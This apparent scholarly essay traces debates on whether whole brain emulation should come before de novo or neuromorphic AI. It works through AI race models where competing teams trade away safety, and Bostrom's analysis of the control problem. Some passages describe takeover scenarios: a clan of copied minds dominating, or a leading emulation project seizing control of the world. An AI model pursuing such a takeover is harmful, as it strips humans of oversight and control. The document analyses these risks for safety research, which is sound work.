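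But the test measures only intelligence, so a change that makes a copy quicker at mathematics and a little colder towards other people would pass. If each round had, say, a 2% chance of damaging something like compassion, the chance of damage over fifty rounds would be 64%. The people running the process might also be the wrong people for it. Early scanning would destroy the brain, which would attract volunteers who like risk, and anyone who ran such an experiment on copies of themselves would have to be comfortable with creating and deleting many broken minds.

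The experimenters could go slowly, giving each improved generation time to work out how to make the next one without changing its values. Or they could stop after a few rounds and have the somewhat cleverer minds work on designing a safe AI. Both plans fail if somebody else with the same technology keeps going, so they require strict regulation or a monopoly. But this selection would be slow for the minds involved, because the only sure way to tell whether a mind is better at hard problems is to give it time to work on some. Other emulations running at the same speed could watch while it did.

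An intelligence explosion that starts from emulations is easier to supervise than one that starts from an AI built from scratch. It also starts from human values, so it could go partly wrong and still leave much that people care about. But humans can be cruel, and a damaged human mind with great power might do worse things than an indifferent machine. This objection means that much of the benefit would depend on how few groups had the technology, but on balance it doesn't show that emulation is the more dangerous technology to have first.

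### Koene: keeping up with the machines

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who had long promoted uploading, wanted emulation for a different reason. Salamon and Shulman hoped that emulations would help people control AI, but Koene thought control was hopeless. He gave a talk on uploading and "universal Darwinism" at a conference in Oxford in January 2011, just before Yudkowsky spoke on why friendly AI is not simple (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011).

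Koene based his argument on natural selection, which he believed operated everywhere and at every scale. An intelligent species that can't adapt will eventually lose its place to something that can. People want AI because it learns and adapts, so he thought it contradictory to expect such a machine to keep an unchangeable friendly goal forever. He also thought it unrealistic to expect the worldwide cooperation needed to ensure that nobody built any other kind. Humans live together reasonably well because none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. Uploading would let people extend this balance to machines by moving onto hardware that they could improve. He expected the necessary projects to take a few decades.

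The claimed contradiction isn't strict, since a chess program can get better at chess while still aiming to win. It is harder to say whether a much more general learner would keep its original goals, and Koene's pessimism was more reasonable there. The argument is weaker on the balance between emulations and AI. A faster computer makes an emulation think faster, but engineers can redesign an AI completely. To keep up, emulations would have to redesign themselves too, which would expose them to the selection Koene described. The minds that stayed competitive might have little in common with the people who had hoped to survive by uploading.

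Replying to Koene in 2012, Philip Rubin made the more basic objection that people who planned to build brains from the neurons up were paying too little attention to the body, culture and surroundings that give a brain's activity its meaning. This is an objection to the timetable more than to the goal, since an emulation would need some kind of body and world anyway. Koene later connected his project more directly with the safety debate, and in 2019 he opened a workshop called *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* at Carboncopies, the foundation he chairs.

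### Would pushing for emulation produce it?

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Computing already attracted so much investment that a few donors would make no difference. Imaging was becoming more automated, and money could help there. Computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra funding there might do the most to speed up emulation.

But all three also speed up brain-like AI, as Salamon told the audience. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had suggested that the knowledge needed for emulation might produce powerful AI well before it produced an emulation. Funding only the scanning might reduce the danger, because a map of the wiring is of limited use to an AI developer who doesn't know how the neurons behave. But if Salamon was right about the bottleneck, funding scanning would also do less to bring emulation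 forward. She concluded only that speeding up emulation was worth investigating.

The Singularity Institute tried to quantify the question at a two-day workshop after its October 2011 summit. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, wrote the workshop report. The participants estimated an 85% chance that neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI would arrive before emulation. They reasoned that emulation requires a working knowledge of all the brain's parts, while someone could build neuromorphic AI with only some of that knowledge. Even Microsoft Windows is difficult to reverse-engineer, and a brain is probably much harder.

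Later writers often repeat the 85%, sometimes without saying what it compares. It concerns which of two technologies that depend on neuroscience would come first, not whether either would arrive before de novo AI. It was the judgement of one workshop rather than the result of a survey of neuroscientists. One reader of the report objected that a good model of a neuron is no closer to an AI than a transistor is. The reply was that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them.

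The participants were gloomy about the alternative too. They gave a roughly 14% chance of a "win" for humanity if de novo AI came first, whether or not its makers had tried to make it friendly. Suppose that a push for neuroscience were certain to bring one of the two brain-based technologies before de novo AI, with an 85% chance that it was the neuromorphic one. The chance of a good outcome would then be

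0.15 × (chance if emulation is first) + 0.85 × (chance if neuromorphic AI is first)

If neuromorphic AI were exactly as dangerous as de novo AI, the push would be worthwhile whenever emulation had a better than 14% chance of a good outcome. If neuromorphic AI had a 10% chance, emulation would need about 37% to make up for it, and if neuromorphic AI had a 5% chance, emulation would need 65%. The 10% and 5% cases are only illustrations, but they show how a small difference between the two kinds of AI can outweigh a large advantage for emulation, because the push would so rarely lead to emulation.

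By a very narrow margin, the workshop participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation. Timing decided it, because they thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The report admitted that the method of collecting the estimates had many shortcomings. Its conclusion is compatible with the 2009 poll, which had asked only whether emulation would be the safer route to machine intelligence. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) says that people had worried for years about emulation research speeding up AGI without making it safer, and had never reached a consensus.

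## 2013: Models of how competition changes caution

Salamon's plan for emulated safety researchers relied on one careful group having a long lead. When several groups are close together in a race, each has a reason to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much caution rational groups would give up in a race where all of them are building the same thing. Several later models start from it.

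In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

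Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Teams don't care who wins if e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The size of μ determines how much recklessness helps a team win. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is a small advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but almost entirely decides who wins if they range from 0 to 0.1.

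Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it gains when this turns a rival's win into its own. An AI that works with probability s is worth s to the team that built it and (1 − e)s to the others, so the gain is es. The team loses if it would have won anyway, because its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. At equilibrium, the expected gain equals the expected loss.

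### Three states of knowledge

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Lowering safety by ε lets a team overtake a rival that is up to ε more capable, and the chance that the best rival lies in that narrow band is ε/μ. So

es × ε/μ = ε/n,  which gives s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it.

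If each team knows its own capability but not the others', its safety level depends on x. Assume that more capable teams still get higher scores, so the most capable team wins. A team with capability x then wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1). When it lowers its safety by ε, it gets the score of a team whose capability is higher by ε/(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The balance of gain and loss is

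es × [(n − 1)x^(n−2)/μ^(n−1)] × ε/(1 − s′) = ε × (x/μ)^(n−1)

Most of this cancels, leaving e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′). Trying a solution of the form s = kx gives e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so

s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), or 1 if that is smaller

The paper has the same result, with the denominator written as en − e + 1. The equation has other solutions, but they go to infinity as x approaches zero, so they can't be safety levels.

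In the third case everyone knows all the capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, that is, s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead Δ is larger than e. This also agrees with the paper.

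Adding a third team lowers the winner's expected safety when μ = 1 and e = 1. With two teams that know only their own capability, s = x/2. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's expected safety is 1/3. With three teams, s = x/3 and the largest of three numbers averages 3/4, so the winner's expected safety is 1/4. The third team makes the winner more capable on average, but every team gives up more safety. The results are the same if the capabilities are public, because the average gap between the top two teams also falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

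The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capability. Such a team has to choose one safety level for all cases, and lowering it adds needless risk whenever the team would have won anyway. By contrast, a team that knows it is weak hardly ever wins, so it has almost nothing to lose by being reckless.

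Public information can make the race even more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the top two are close, even if both are very capable. Doubling μ roughly halves the chance that two teams are within a given distance of each other, but it cuts the chance that both fall below a given level to a quarter. That is why public information is riskier in the third row. Lower enmity can make public information the safer case, as in the last row, because a leader that knows it is ahead by more than 0.5 can then choose complete safety and still win.

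Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. With e = 0.5 and private information, going from two teams to five raises it from 19% to 44% when μ = 2. When μ = 4, the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because it is very unlikely that all five teams are weak.

None of these percentages is a forecast, since nobody knows how to measure μ for real developers.

### One emulation team and one AI team

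Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards approaches in which teams gain little by taking risks. Emulation might be one, because a team that skipped the checks on its brain scan would often end up with a model that didn't work. But Shulman had worried that a rough copy of a brain could be useful before anyone could make a faithful one. In that case, teams would gain by rushing emulation too.

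Under the public-information formula, a push for emulation is most dangerous when it narrows the AI team's lead without putting emulation well ahead. Suppose one team is working on emulation and another on de novo AI, e = 1, and everyone can see how far along both are. If the AI team leads by 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. A campaign for emulation that cuts the lead to 0.2 also cuts the AI team's safety level to 0.2. If the campaign continues until emulation leads by 0.8, the emulation team wins with a safety level of 0.8. This assumes that the AI team sees the emulation team as a threat. An AI company that has never thought about emulation won't lower its safety level because of it.

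The model also fits the race between routes badly because it leaves out time. Cutting precautions changes who wins but not when. The model therefore supports the worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race between states would divert resources from safety research, but not the worry that it would leave less time for that research.

The model also assumes that every team is building the same technology, so the same level of precaution gives each team the same risk, and that the first machine ends the race. But an emulation and a de novo AI could carry quite different risks at the same level of precaution, and Salamon expected a second race, this one to build AGI, if emulation came first.

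Finally, the model treats the teams' capabilities as independent, but both routes use computers and may draw on the same neuroscience. If half of each team's possible capability came from shared inputs, then with μ = 1 and e = 1 the average gap between two teams would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and so would the leader's expected safety under public information. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) reach a related conclusion about product releases, finding that premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more correlated. In their model, firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience. Teams on two separate routes might therefore race less fiercely than two companies training similar language models.

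Shared inputs also make it harder to change the order of the routes. If a discovery about the brain advances both teams equally, Δ stays the same and the model's result doesn't change, although in the real world both machines would arrive sooner. People disagree about how much emulation research helps AI. At the Carboncopies workshop, Koene and Sandberg thought it might not help much.

### Luck, the loser's machine and the cost of disaster

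In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version a team whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the results become those of the 2013 paper. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%.

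Luck makes teams more careful, because cutting safety does less to improve their chances of winning. It also limits the surprising result that public information can be riskier than private information. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, this happens only when m is above about 6. Below that, learning that the race isn't close reduces risk more than learning that it is close increases it.

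In the historical examples, openness intensified one race and secrecy another. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. Secrecy intensified the missile race. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. These cases illustrate the mechanisms but don't test them, since only one example was selected for each combination of secrecy and gap.

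Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety. This fits the two routes better, since the losing route may still produce its own machine. Suppose the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each team sees losing as the worst outcome (e = 1), no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and the team with the best score always wins. Each team's safety is then half what it is when only the winner's precautions count. This is because a team cares about its precautions only if it wins, and even then its rival's precautions determine half of the overall safety.

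Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be sufficiently worse than losing, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

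The 2013 model can represent some of this as lower enmity (e). If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −9, then e is 0.1 on the model's scale. Mutual fear of catastrophe reduces the risk more when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67% to about 10% if capabilities are public, but only to 39% if each team knows only its own.

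According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of even a very large shared loss may not deter states from deploying early. If a state is sure that its rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, it faces the catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice.

### Races with more than one move

Real developers can change course as a race goes on. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which reckless developers move v times as fast as careful ones but risk, with probability p, a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

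If the final prize is close and large, reckless developers reach it v times as fast as careful ones, but each has a probability p of losing its winnings. Two developers who would share the prize both do better by being careful if p > 1 − 1/v. But a reckless developer racing against a careful one takes the whole prize, so careful behaviour spreads by imitation only if p > 1 − 1/(3v). When reckless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, regulation helps because everyone would be better off careful, but recklessness spreads without it. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation, and below 33%, regulation makes them worse off.

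For that last result, Han and colleagues measured welfare by averaging over the developers, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. Including that harm would justify regulation at lower risks. When the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more and careful strategies win more often. On this reasoning, developers on a slow route such as emulation would have less reason to be reckless than AI companies expecting AGI soon.

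*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a version of the game in which each safe move advances a company by 1, each unsafe move advances it by 1.5, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. The models chose more extreme policies than people did, so they may be poor stand-ins for human executives in such studies.

In other models, teams can wait until they understand a technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard with little chance of winning usually holds back. A fairly capable laggard facing a bitter rival takes the risk, and the shared risk falls if that laggard catches up. This reverses the 2013 result, in which a close race is the most dangerous.

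In their model, safety research can also backfire. Suppose two states use a limited version of some system, with a 5% risk of disaster, because the full version has a 40% risk. Researchers then cut the full version's risk to 20%. If both states switch to it, their risk rises from 5% to 20%. Further research would eventually bring the risk down again.

Rivals racing to develop several technologies can bargain with each other. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In a race between AI and emulation, a state behind in AI might agree to stop developing it in exchange for brain maps and scanning methods. It would have to believe that emulation was worth having, and the leader would have to be able to verify that the laggard had stopped.

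### Putting the calendar back

By 2026 economists had built models in which a race changes how fast AI develops. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so competition reduces both the time available for safety work and the effort put into it. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

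Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

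Take the simple case in which the chance of disaster per year is the same however far the leader has gone past the threshold. Racing side by side makes both firms' profits grow faster than keeping pace with safety would. Two level firms do better by keeping pace if

yearly disaster rate > (1 − g) × yearly profit growth when both race

If racing together raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the break-even rate is 10% a year. Racing can continue above that rate because each firm might still prefer to get ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms always race when risk is low, may either race or hold back when it is intermediate, and never race when it is high. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain.

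Secrecy is harmful in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. The 2013 model doesn't include this effect because its teams choose only once and can't react to what they see. Fudenberg and Koh's model is therefore more relevant to agreements to slow down, which require repeated checking.

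*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When a common rule limits how much computing power each company may use for research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

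Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. The 69 months is the model's result, and it depends heavily on how useful each extra month is. In the model, safety researchers learn at a steady rate, and each month's work makes every later system about 8% less dangerous, which compounds to a roughly eightyfold reduction over the 51 extra months. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, going slowly would only prolong the exposure to risk.

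Modest restraint adds little time. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research extends the 18 months to only about 22, because the computers keep improving. Restraint by a single company also achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

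Gan found one other way to slow the companies to the pace of the common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the added danger from its own research. The 2013 formula seems to imply the opposite, because when companies have equal knowledge, Δ is zero and the winner takes no precautions. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model could still pull ahead by cutting its own precautions, while in Gan's ideal case every company would immediately share whatever one gained by going faster. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, so they fall somewhere between the two cases.

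### The case for open emulation research

Openness was also a central question in Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, which examined how computer security would affect conflict over emulations. Emulations need computing power to run, so control over processors would bring wealth and military strength. If owners can protect their machines, people who want to run emulations have to buy or rent the hardware. If attackers can easily steal processing time, they can run copies at other people's expense and use those copies to steal more. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if computers were secure, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if they were not.

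Open research makes emulation safer if the computers running emulations are secure, partly because no single group then has all the emulations. This would also reduce the danger Shulman had described of one clan of copies taking over. If the computers are insecure, publishing the software helps people who steal emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg thought there were some grounds for expecting good security, and tentatively recommended open science and free software.

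However, openness would not give everyone equal power. Groups with the same brain scans and software would still differ in how many processors they owned, so the race could shift from knowledge to hardware. Gan's result therefore applies only partly to emulation.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while processors were slower, because its effects would then be more gradual. Hanson had made a similar argument in 1994. An earlier date leaves fewer years to prepare for emulations, but the recommendation makes sense if avoiding a sudden change is worth more than those years.

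They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More emulations would then exist at the start, presumably because laboratories would already have many scans when the models were ready. This suggestion is in tension with the 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg co-wrote and which warned about neuroscience maturing last. A larger and more varied first population might be harder for one person's copies to dominate, but it would appear all at once.

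With two routes, open research also has a drawback that doesn't depend on computer security, because AI developers can read published neuron models and learning rules as easily as emulation researchers can.

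## 2014: Bostrom weighs whether to promote emulation

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether people who fear AI should promote emulation research. He left the option open, but set four conditions that few people could accept together.

Bostrom called the challenge of making sure that a superintelligence does what its makers want "the control problem". The harder this problem looks for AI, the more attractive emulation becomes, because it starts from a human mind. He mostly judged policies from an "impersonal" standpoint, which gives future people the same weight as people alive now and so puts avoiding extinction ahead of nearly everything else.

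### Aiming for the best and getting the worst

Suppose emulation would be the safest form of machine intelligence to have first, de novo AI the next safest and neuromorphic AI the most dangerous. Promoting emulation could still make things worse, because the research could lead to neuromorphic AI first, when de novo AI would have come first without the push. Bostrom calls this kind of link a technology coupling, a term he credits to Shulman. Two technologies are coupled if developing one has a strong tendency to lead to the other, either as a necessary step on the way or as an application that nobody will resist.

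Bostrom thought it debatable how tightly emulation and neuromorphic AI were coupled. An emulation project might not need a theory of cognition, but it would collect a lot of anatomical data and improve models of how cortical networks function, and he saw a good chance that somebody would turn these into AI before the emulation was finished. He made a stronger claim that September in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that work on emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

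As evidence, Bostrom listed AI techniques with biological origins. Artificial neurons came from neuroanatomy, reinforcement learning from behaviourist psychology, and genetic algorithms from the theory of evolution. These examples show that AI researchers borrow readily from biology, but they are weak evidence about emulation because none of them required a detailed brain map. His list of unanswered questions is better evidence. It includes how the brain holds structured information in working memory, whether there is a standard unit of cortical circuitry, and how such units learn. An emulation project might well answer some of these questions, and AI developers could use the answers.

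Bostrom distinguished emulation from neuromorphic AI by motivation. He counted a machine as an emulation if it reproduced the values, or the whole range of mental tendencies, of a particular person or a generic human being, because that would plausibly affect the control problem. Neuromorphic AI would lack human motives by default. It might also lack a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and then experience with people would help little in predicting what it could do.

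Bostrom claimed only that neuromorphic AI is less safe on average, because people can copy pieces of the brain without understanding the whole, while building a mind from scratch usually requires understanding it. Large language models have weakened that argument, because their developers train them without understanding in detail how they work. The safety gap between neuromorphic AI and AI built from scratch may therefore be smaller than it seemed in 2014.

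### Three advantages, marked down

Even if a push for emulation did produce emulation, that would help only if emulation were safer than AI. Bostrom considered three reasons to think so and discounted each one.

One argument for emulation is that people would understand an emulation's abilities better, because they have long experience of human minds and none of human-level AI. Bostrom found this plausible for an unmodified copy. But once engineers start to enhance the copy, experience with ordinary people becomes a poor guide, whereas careful programmers might design an AI that stays understandable as it changes. Here too he was comparing emulation with AI that somebody had designed.

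Another claimed advantage of emulations is that they would inherit human motives. Bostrom replied that copying a person's judgment might require a very accurate emulation, and Shulman had already warned that cruder emulations might be used first. Even an accurate one may not be safe, because people can be selfish and cruel, and it is hard to predict what even a virtuous person would do with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world. Bostrom did accept that an emulation would be more likely to have humanlike motives than an AI that cares only about paperclips. In the comments on *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group that covered the book in 2014 and 2015, one member suggested learning from elephants, which don't hunt or make war, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

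In an earlier chapter Bostrom described ways to keep an emulation's motives from going wrong. Researchers might give it the digital equivalent of mood-altering drugs, whose effects would be easier to test in software than in tissue. Or a project could enhance a few emulations at a time and have a panel of unenhanced ones examine them. The other emulations would get the enhancement only if the panel was satisfied.

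But such experiments would use human minds as test subjects. Regulation or ethical concerns might delay research on motives while other people kept making emulations cleverer, or less scrupulous teams might take the lead. Bostrom thought this counted somewhat against emulation. In its favour, he thought people would probably recognise that an emulation can suffer, but might not notice suffering in an alien kind of AI.

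The last claimed advantage of emulation is a slower takeoff, which would give people longer to react as machines passed from human level to superintelligence. Bostrom said it wasn't clear why emulation would slow the takeoff. Emulations might need so much computing power that little would be left for a sudden expansion. They might also surpass humans only in speed and numbers, while an AI could absorb all the available computers into one giant intellect. But a slower takeoff would also make it more likely that several rival powers would emerge instead of one, and he was "very doubtful" that this would be good.

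Katja Grace (2014), who ran the reading group, gave a reason in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* to expect emulation to arrive abruptly. Technology usually improves in small steps because people have to design each improvement, but emulation would copy a finished design from nature. Grace compared this to breaking into a locked store where an advanced civilisation keeps its nanotechnology. People's lock-picking tools could improve for years without producing any nanotechnology, and then people would suddenly have it once the lock opened.

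Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that emulation was especially likely to cause a big jump in capability. But he pointed out that there are many stages between learning a few principles from the brain and copying it exactly. People would probably use what they learned along the way to build better AI, so they might never get to emulation itself. He could still imagine a huge jump if scanning and computing advanced quickly while neuroscience stayed weak. Grace answered that a jump was likely at many of those intermediate stages, because a large part of the capability would still come from copying.

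This tradeoff complicates the case for emulation. If neuroscientists gradually come to understand the brain, people get more warning that emulation is coming, but AI developers also have time to use that knowledge. If neuroscientists don't understand the brain, AI developers have less knowledge to use, but emulation arrives with less warning.

However, a sudden arrival need not lead to a fast takeoff. Eth observed that the world already had seven billion minds of human intelligence and none of them had taken it over. He also expected the brain's messy design to limit how quickly anyone could improve an emulation. His argument is reasonable for the first few copies, but much less reassuring for millions of fast ones.

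### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom regarded mature AI as more powerful than emulation, because its designers can leave out features the brain inherited from evolution and let programs pass skills directly to one another. AI would therefore make emulation obsolete, except for preserving individual people. If emulation came first, there would still be reason to build AI later, so the world would face two dangerous transitions, when starting with AI might have meant only one.

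If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe in the transition to emulation and p₂ is the chance in the later transition to AI, given that humanity has survived the first, then

total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

Suppose, for illustration, that AI would carry a 50% risk if it came first and that the transition to emulation carries a 10% risk. Starting with emulation is then safer only if it lowers the later AI risk below (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 44%. If emulations cut that risk to 30%, the total risk is 37%. If they make no difference, the total is 55%, which is higher than the 50% risk of building AI first.

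Bostrom thought emulations would probably reduce the later risk from AI. Like Salamon, he expected fast and numerous emulations to be better placed than people to control AI, but he gave this little weight because AI could still be far ahead of them. Emulations would help more if they were cleverer than most people, as copies of very clever people might be.

Bostrom also took up Salamon's point about the leader's head start. In his example, a six-month lead gives emulations running at 100,000 times human speed 50,000 subjective years to work on the control problem. If the leading project used that time to take control of the world, its emulations could work on the problem for as long as they liked.

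In his 2017 reply to Bostrom, Eth accepted that there would be two transitions but argued that it was still better to start with emulation. He thought the transition to emulation was the smaller risk, and that the effect of emulations on the transition to AI mattered most. Fast emulations could give an AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from than ordinary people could. And if a team of emulations chosen for intelligence and good character couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to.

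That last argument compares two teams with the same task, but one may have more time than the other. Emulations would also speed up the building of AI, while ordinary people might have decades longer to prepare. Bostrom said the emulation route should look attractive only to someone who, after allowing for how much humanity might improve in the meantime, is still "quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage an AI transition".

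Bostrom had argued earlier in the chapter that if everything happened twice as fast, people would have half as many years to prepare but would do the same amount of preparation. Emulations would therefore improve the odds only if they sped up work on control more than work on AI. He saw some reason to hope that greater intelligence would do this, because control seemed to depend more on foresight and theory, and building AI more on trial and error.

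Waiting also carries risk. Bostrom distinguished step risks, which come with a transition, from state risks, which build up the longer a situation lasts. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve it. A soldier with his head above a parapet faces a state risk. Bostrom judged the state risk in 2014 to be low, so a decade's delay would add little danger. The state risk might be higher in a world of competing emulations. If that world had a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, a 20-year wait for AI would carry about an 18% chance of catastrophe, and the work done in those years would have to reduce the AI risk by more than that.

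In the reading group, Kenzi Amodei argued that Bostrom had underestimated the state risk even for the present. There are about 10²² observable stars and no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so something must usually prevent it. The obstacle is probably not a runaway AI, since an AI that spread across the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation that did. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is therefore likely to be some other danger, and delay gives that danger more time to occur. A reader replied in the comments on *Superintelligence 27* that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to be the obstacle, which suggests that humanity has already passed it. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. Amodei was discussing computer hardware, but the argument applies to any delay.

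Bostrom also acknowledged that people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to hurry, because almost everyone alive today will die within a century unless technology saves them. In his example, 1% of these people die each year and the intelligence explosion carries a 20% risk of extinction, so bringing it forward by a year might be worth raising the risk to 21%. From this standpoint, he thought faster progress towards emulation was desirable.

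### How much spillover is too much?

These arguments fit into a small decision tree. Bostrom gave no probabilities, so the numbers here are made up for illustration. In this example, without a push for emulation, de novo AI would come first and carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. A push has a 30% chance of changing which machine comes first. If it does, neuromorphic AI arrives instead of emulation with probability q, the spillover.

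| What happens | Probability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No push: de novo AI first | 100% | 50% |
| Push: de novo AI still first, but sooner | 70% | 51% |
| Push: emulation first, then AI | 30% × (1 − q) | 37% |
| Push: neuromorphic AI first | 30% × q | 60% |

The extra percentage point in the second row reflects Bostrom's warning that a failed push might still help AI developers and leave less time to prepare. Adding up the three branches gives

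risk with a push = 0.7 × 51% + 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 37% + q × 60%] = 46.8% + 6.9% × q

This equals the 50% risk of not promoting emulation when q is about 46%. Promoting emulation lowers the risk if there is less spillover than that and raises it if there is more. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the made-up numbers | Promotion pays only if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
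| Emulations cut the later AI risk to 20%, not 30% | 61% |
| Emulations don't cut the later AI risk at all | It never pays |
| The transition to emulation carries a 20% risk, not 10% | 23% |
| Neuromorphic AI carries a 90% risk, not 60% | 20% |
| Neuromorphic AI is no worse than de novo AI (50%) | 82% |
| A failed push adds 3 percentage points of risk, not 1 | 26% |

The 2011 workshop had put the chance of neuromorphic AI beating emulation at 85%, and if q is that high, promotion does harm in every row. Changing this result would take two favourable assumptions at once. If neuromorphic AI is no worse than de novo AI and emulations also cut the later AI risk to 20%, the threshold rises to 89%, above the workshop's estimate.

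Most pushes for emulation fail in this example, so even a small harm from each failure cancels much of the benefit of the rare successes.

### When a push could change the order

The 30% in the example depends on how close together the two technologies would arrive without a push. Bostrom pointed out that if emulation was going to come first anyway, a push would only make it arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare.

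In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so not before about 2029. People would see its many preparatory steps coming, whereas AI could arrive through an unexpected breakthrough. A push for emulation would therefore matter mainly if machine intelligence of any kind came late. Such a push might suit someone who wanted superintelligence in time to prevent other disasters but feared setting off AI too early. Bostrom thought the dates were too uncertain to give this argument much weight.

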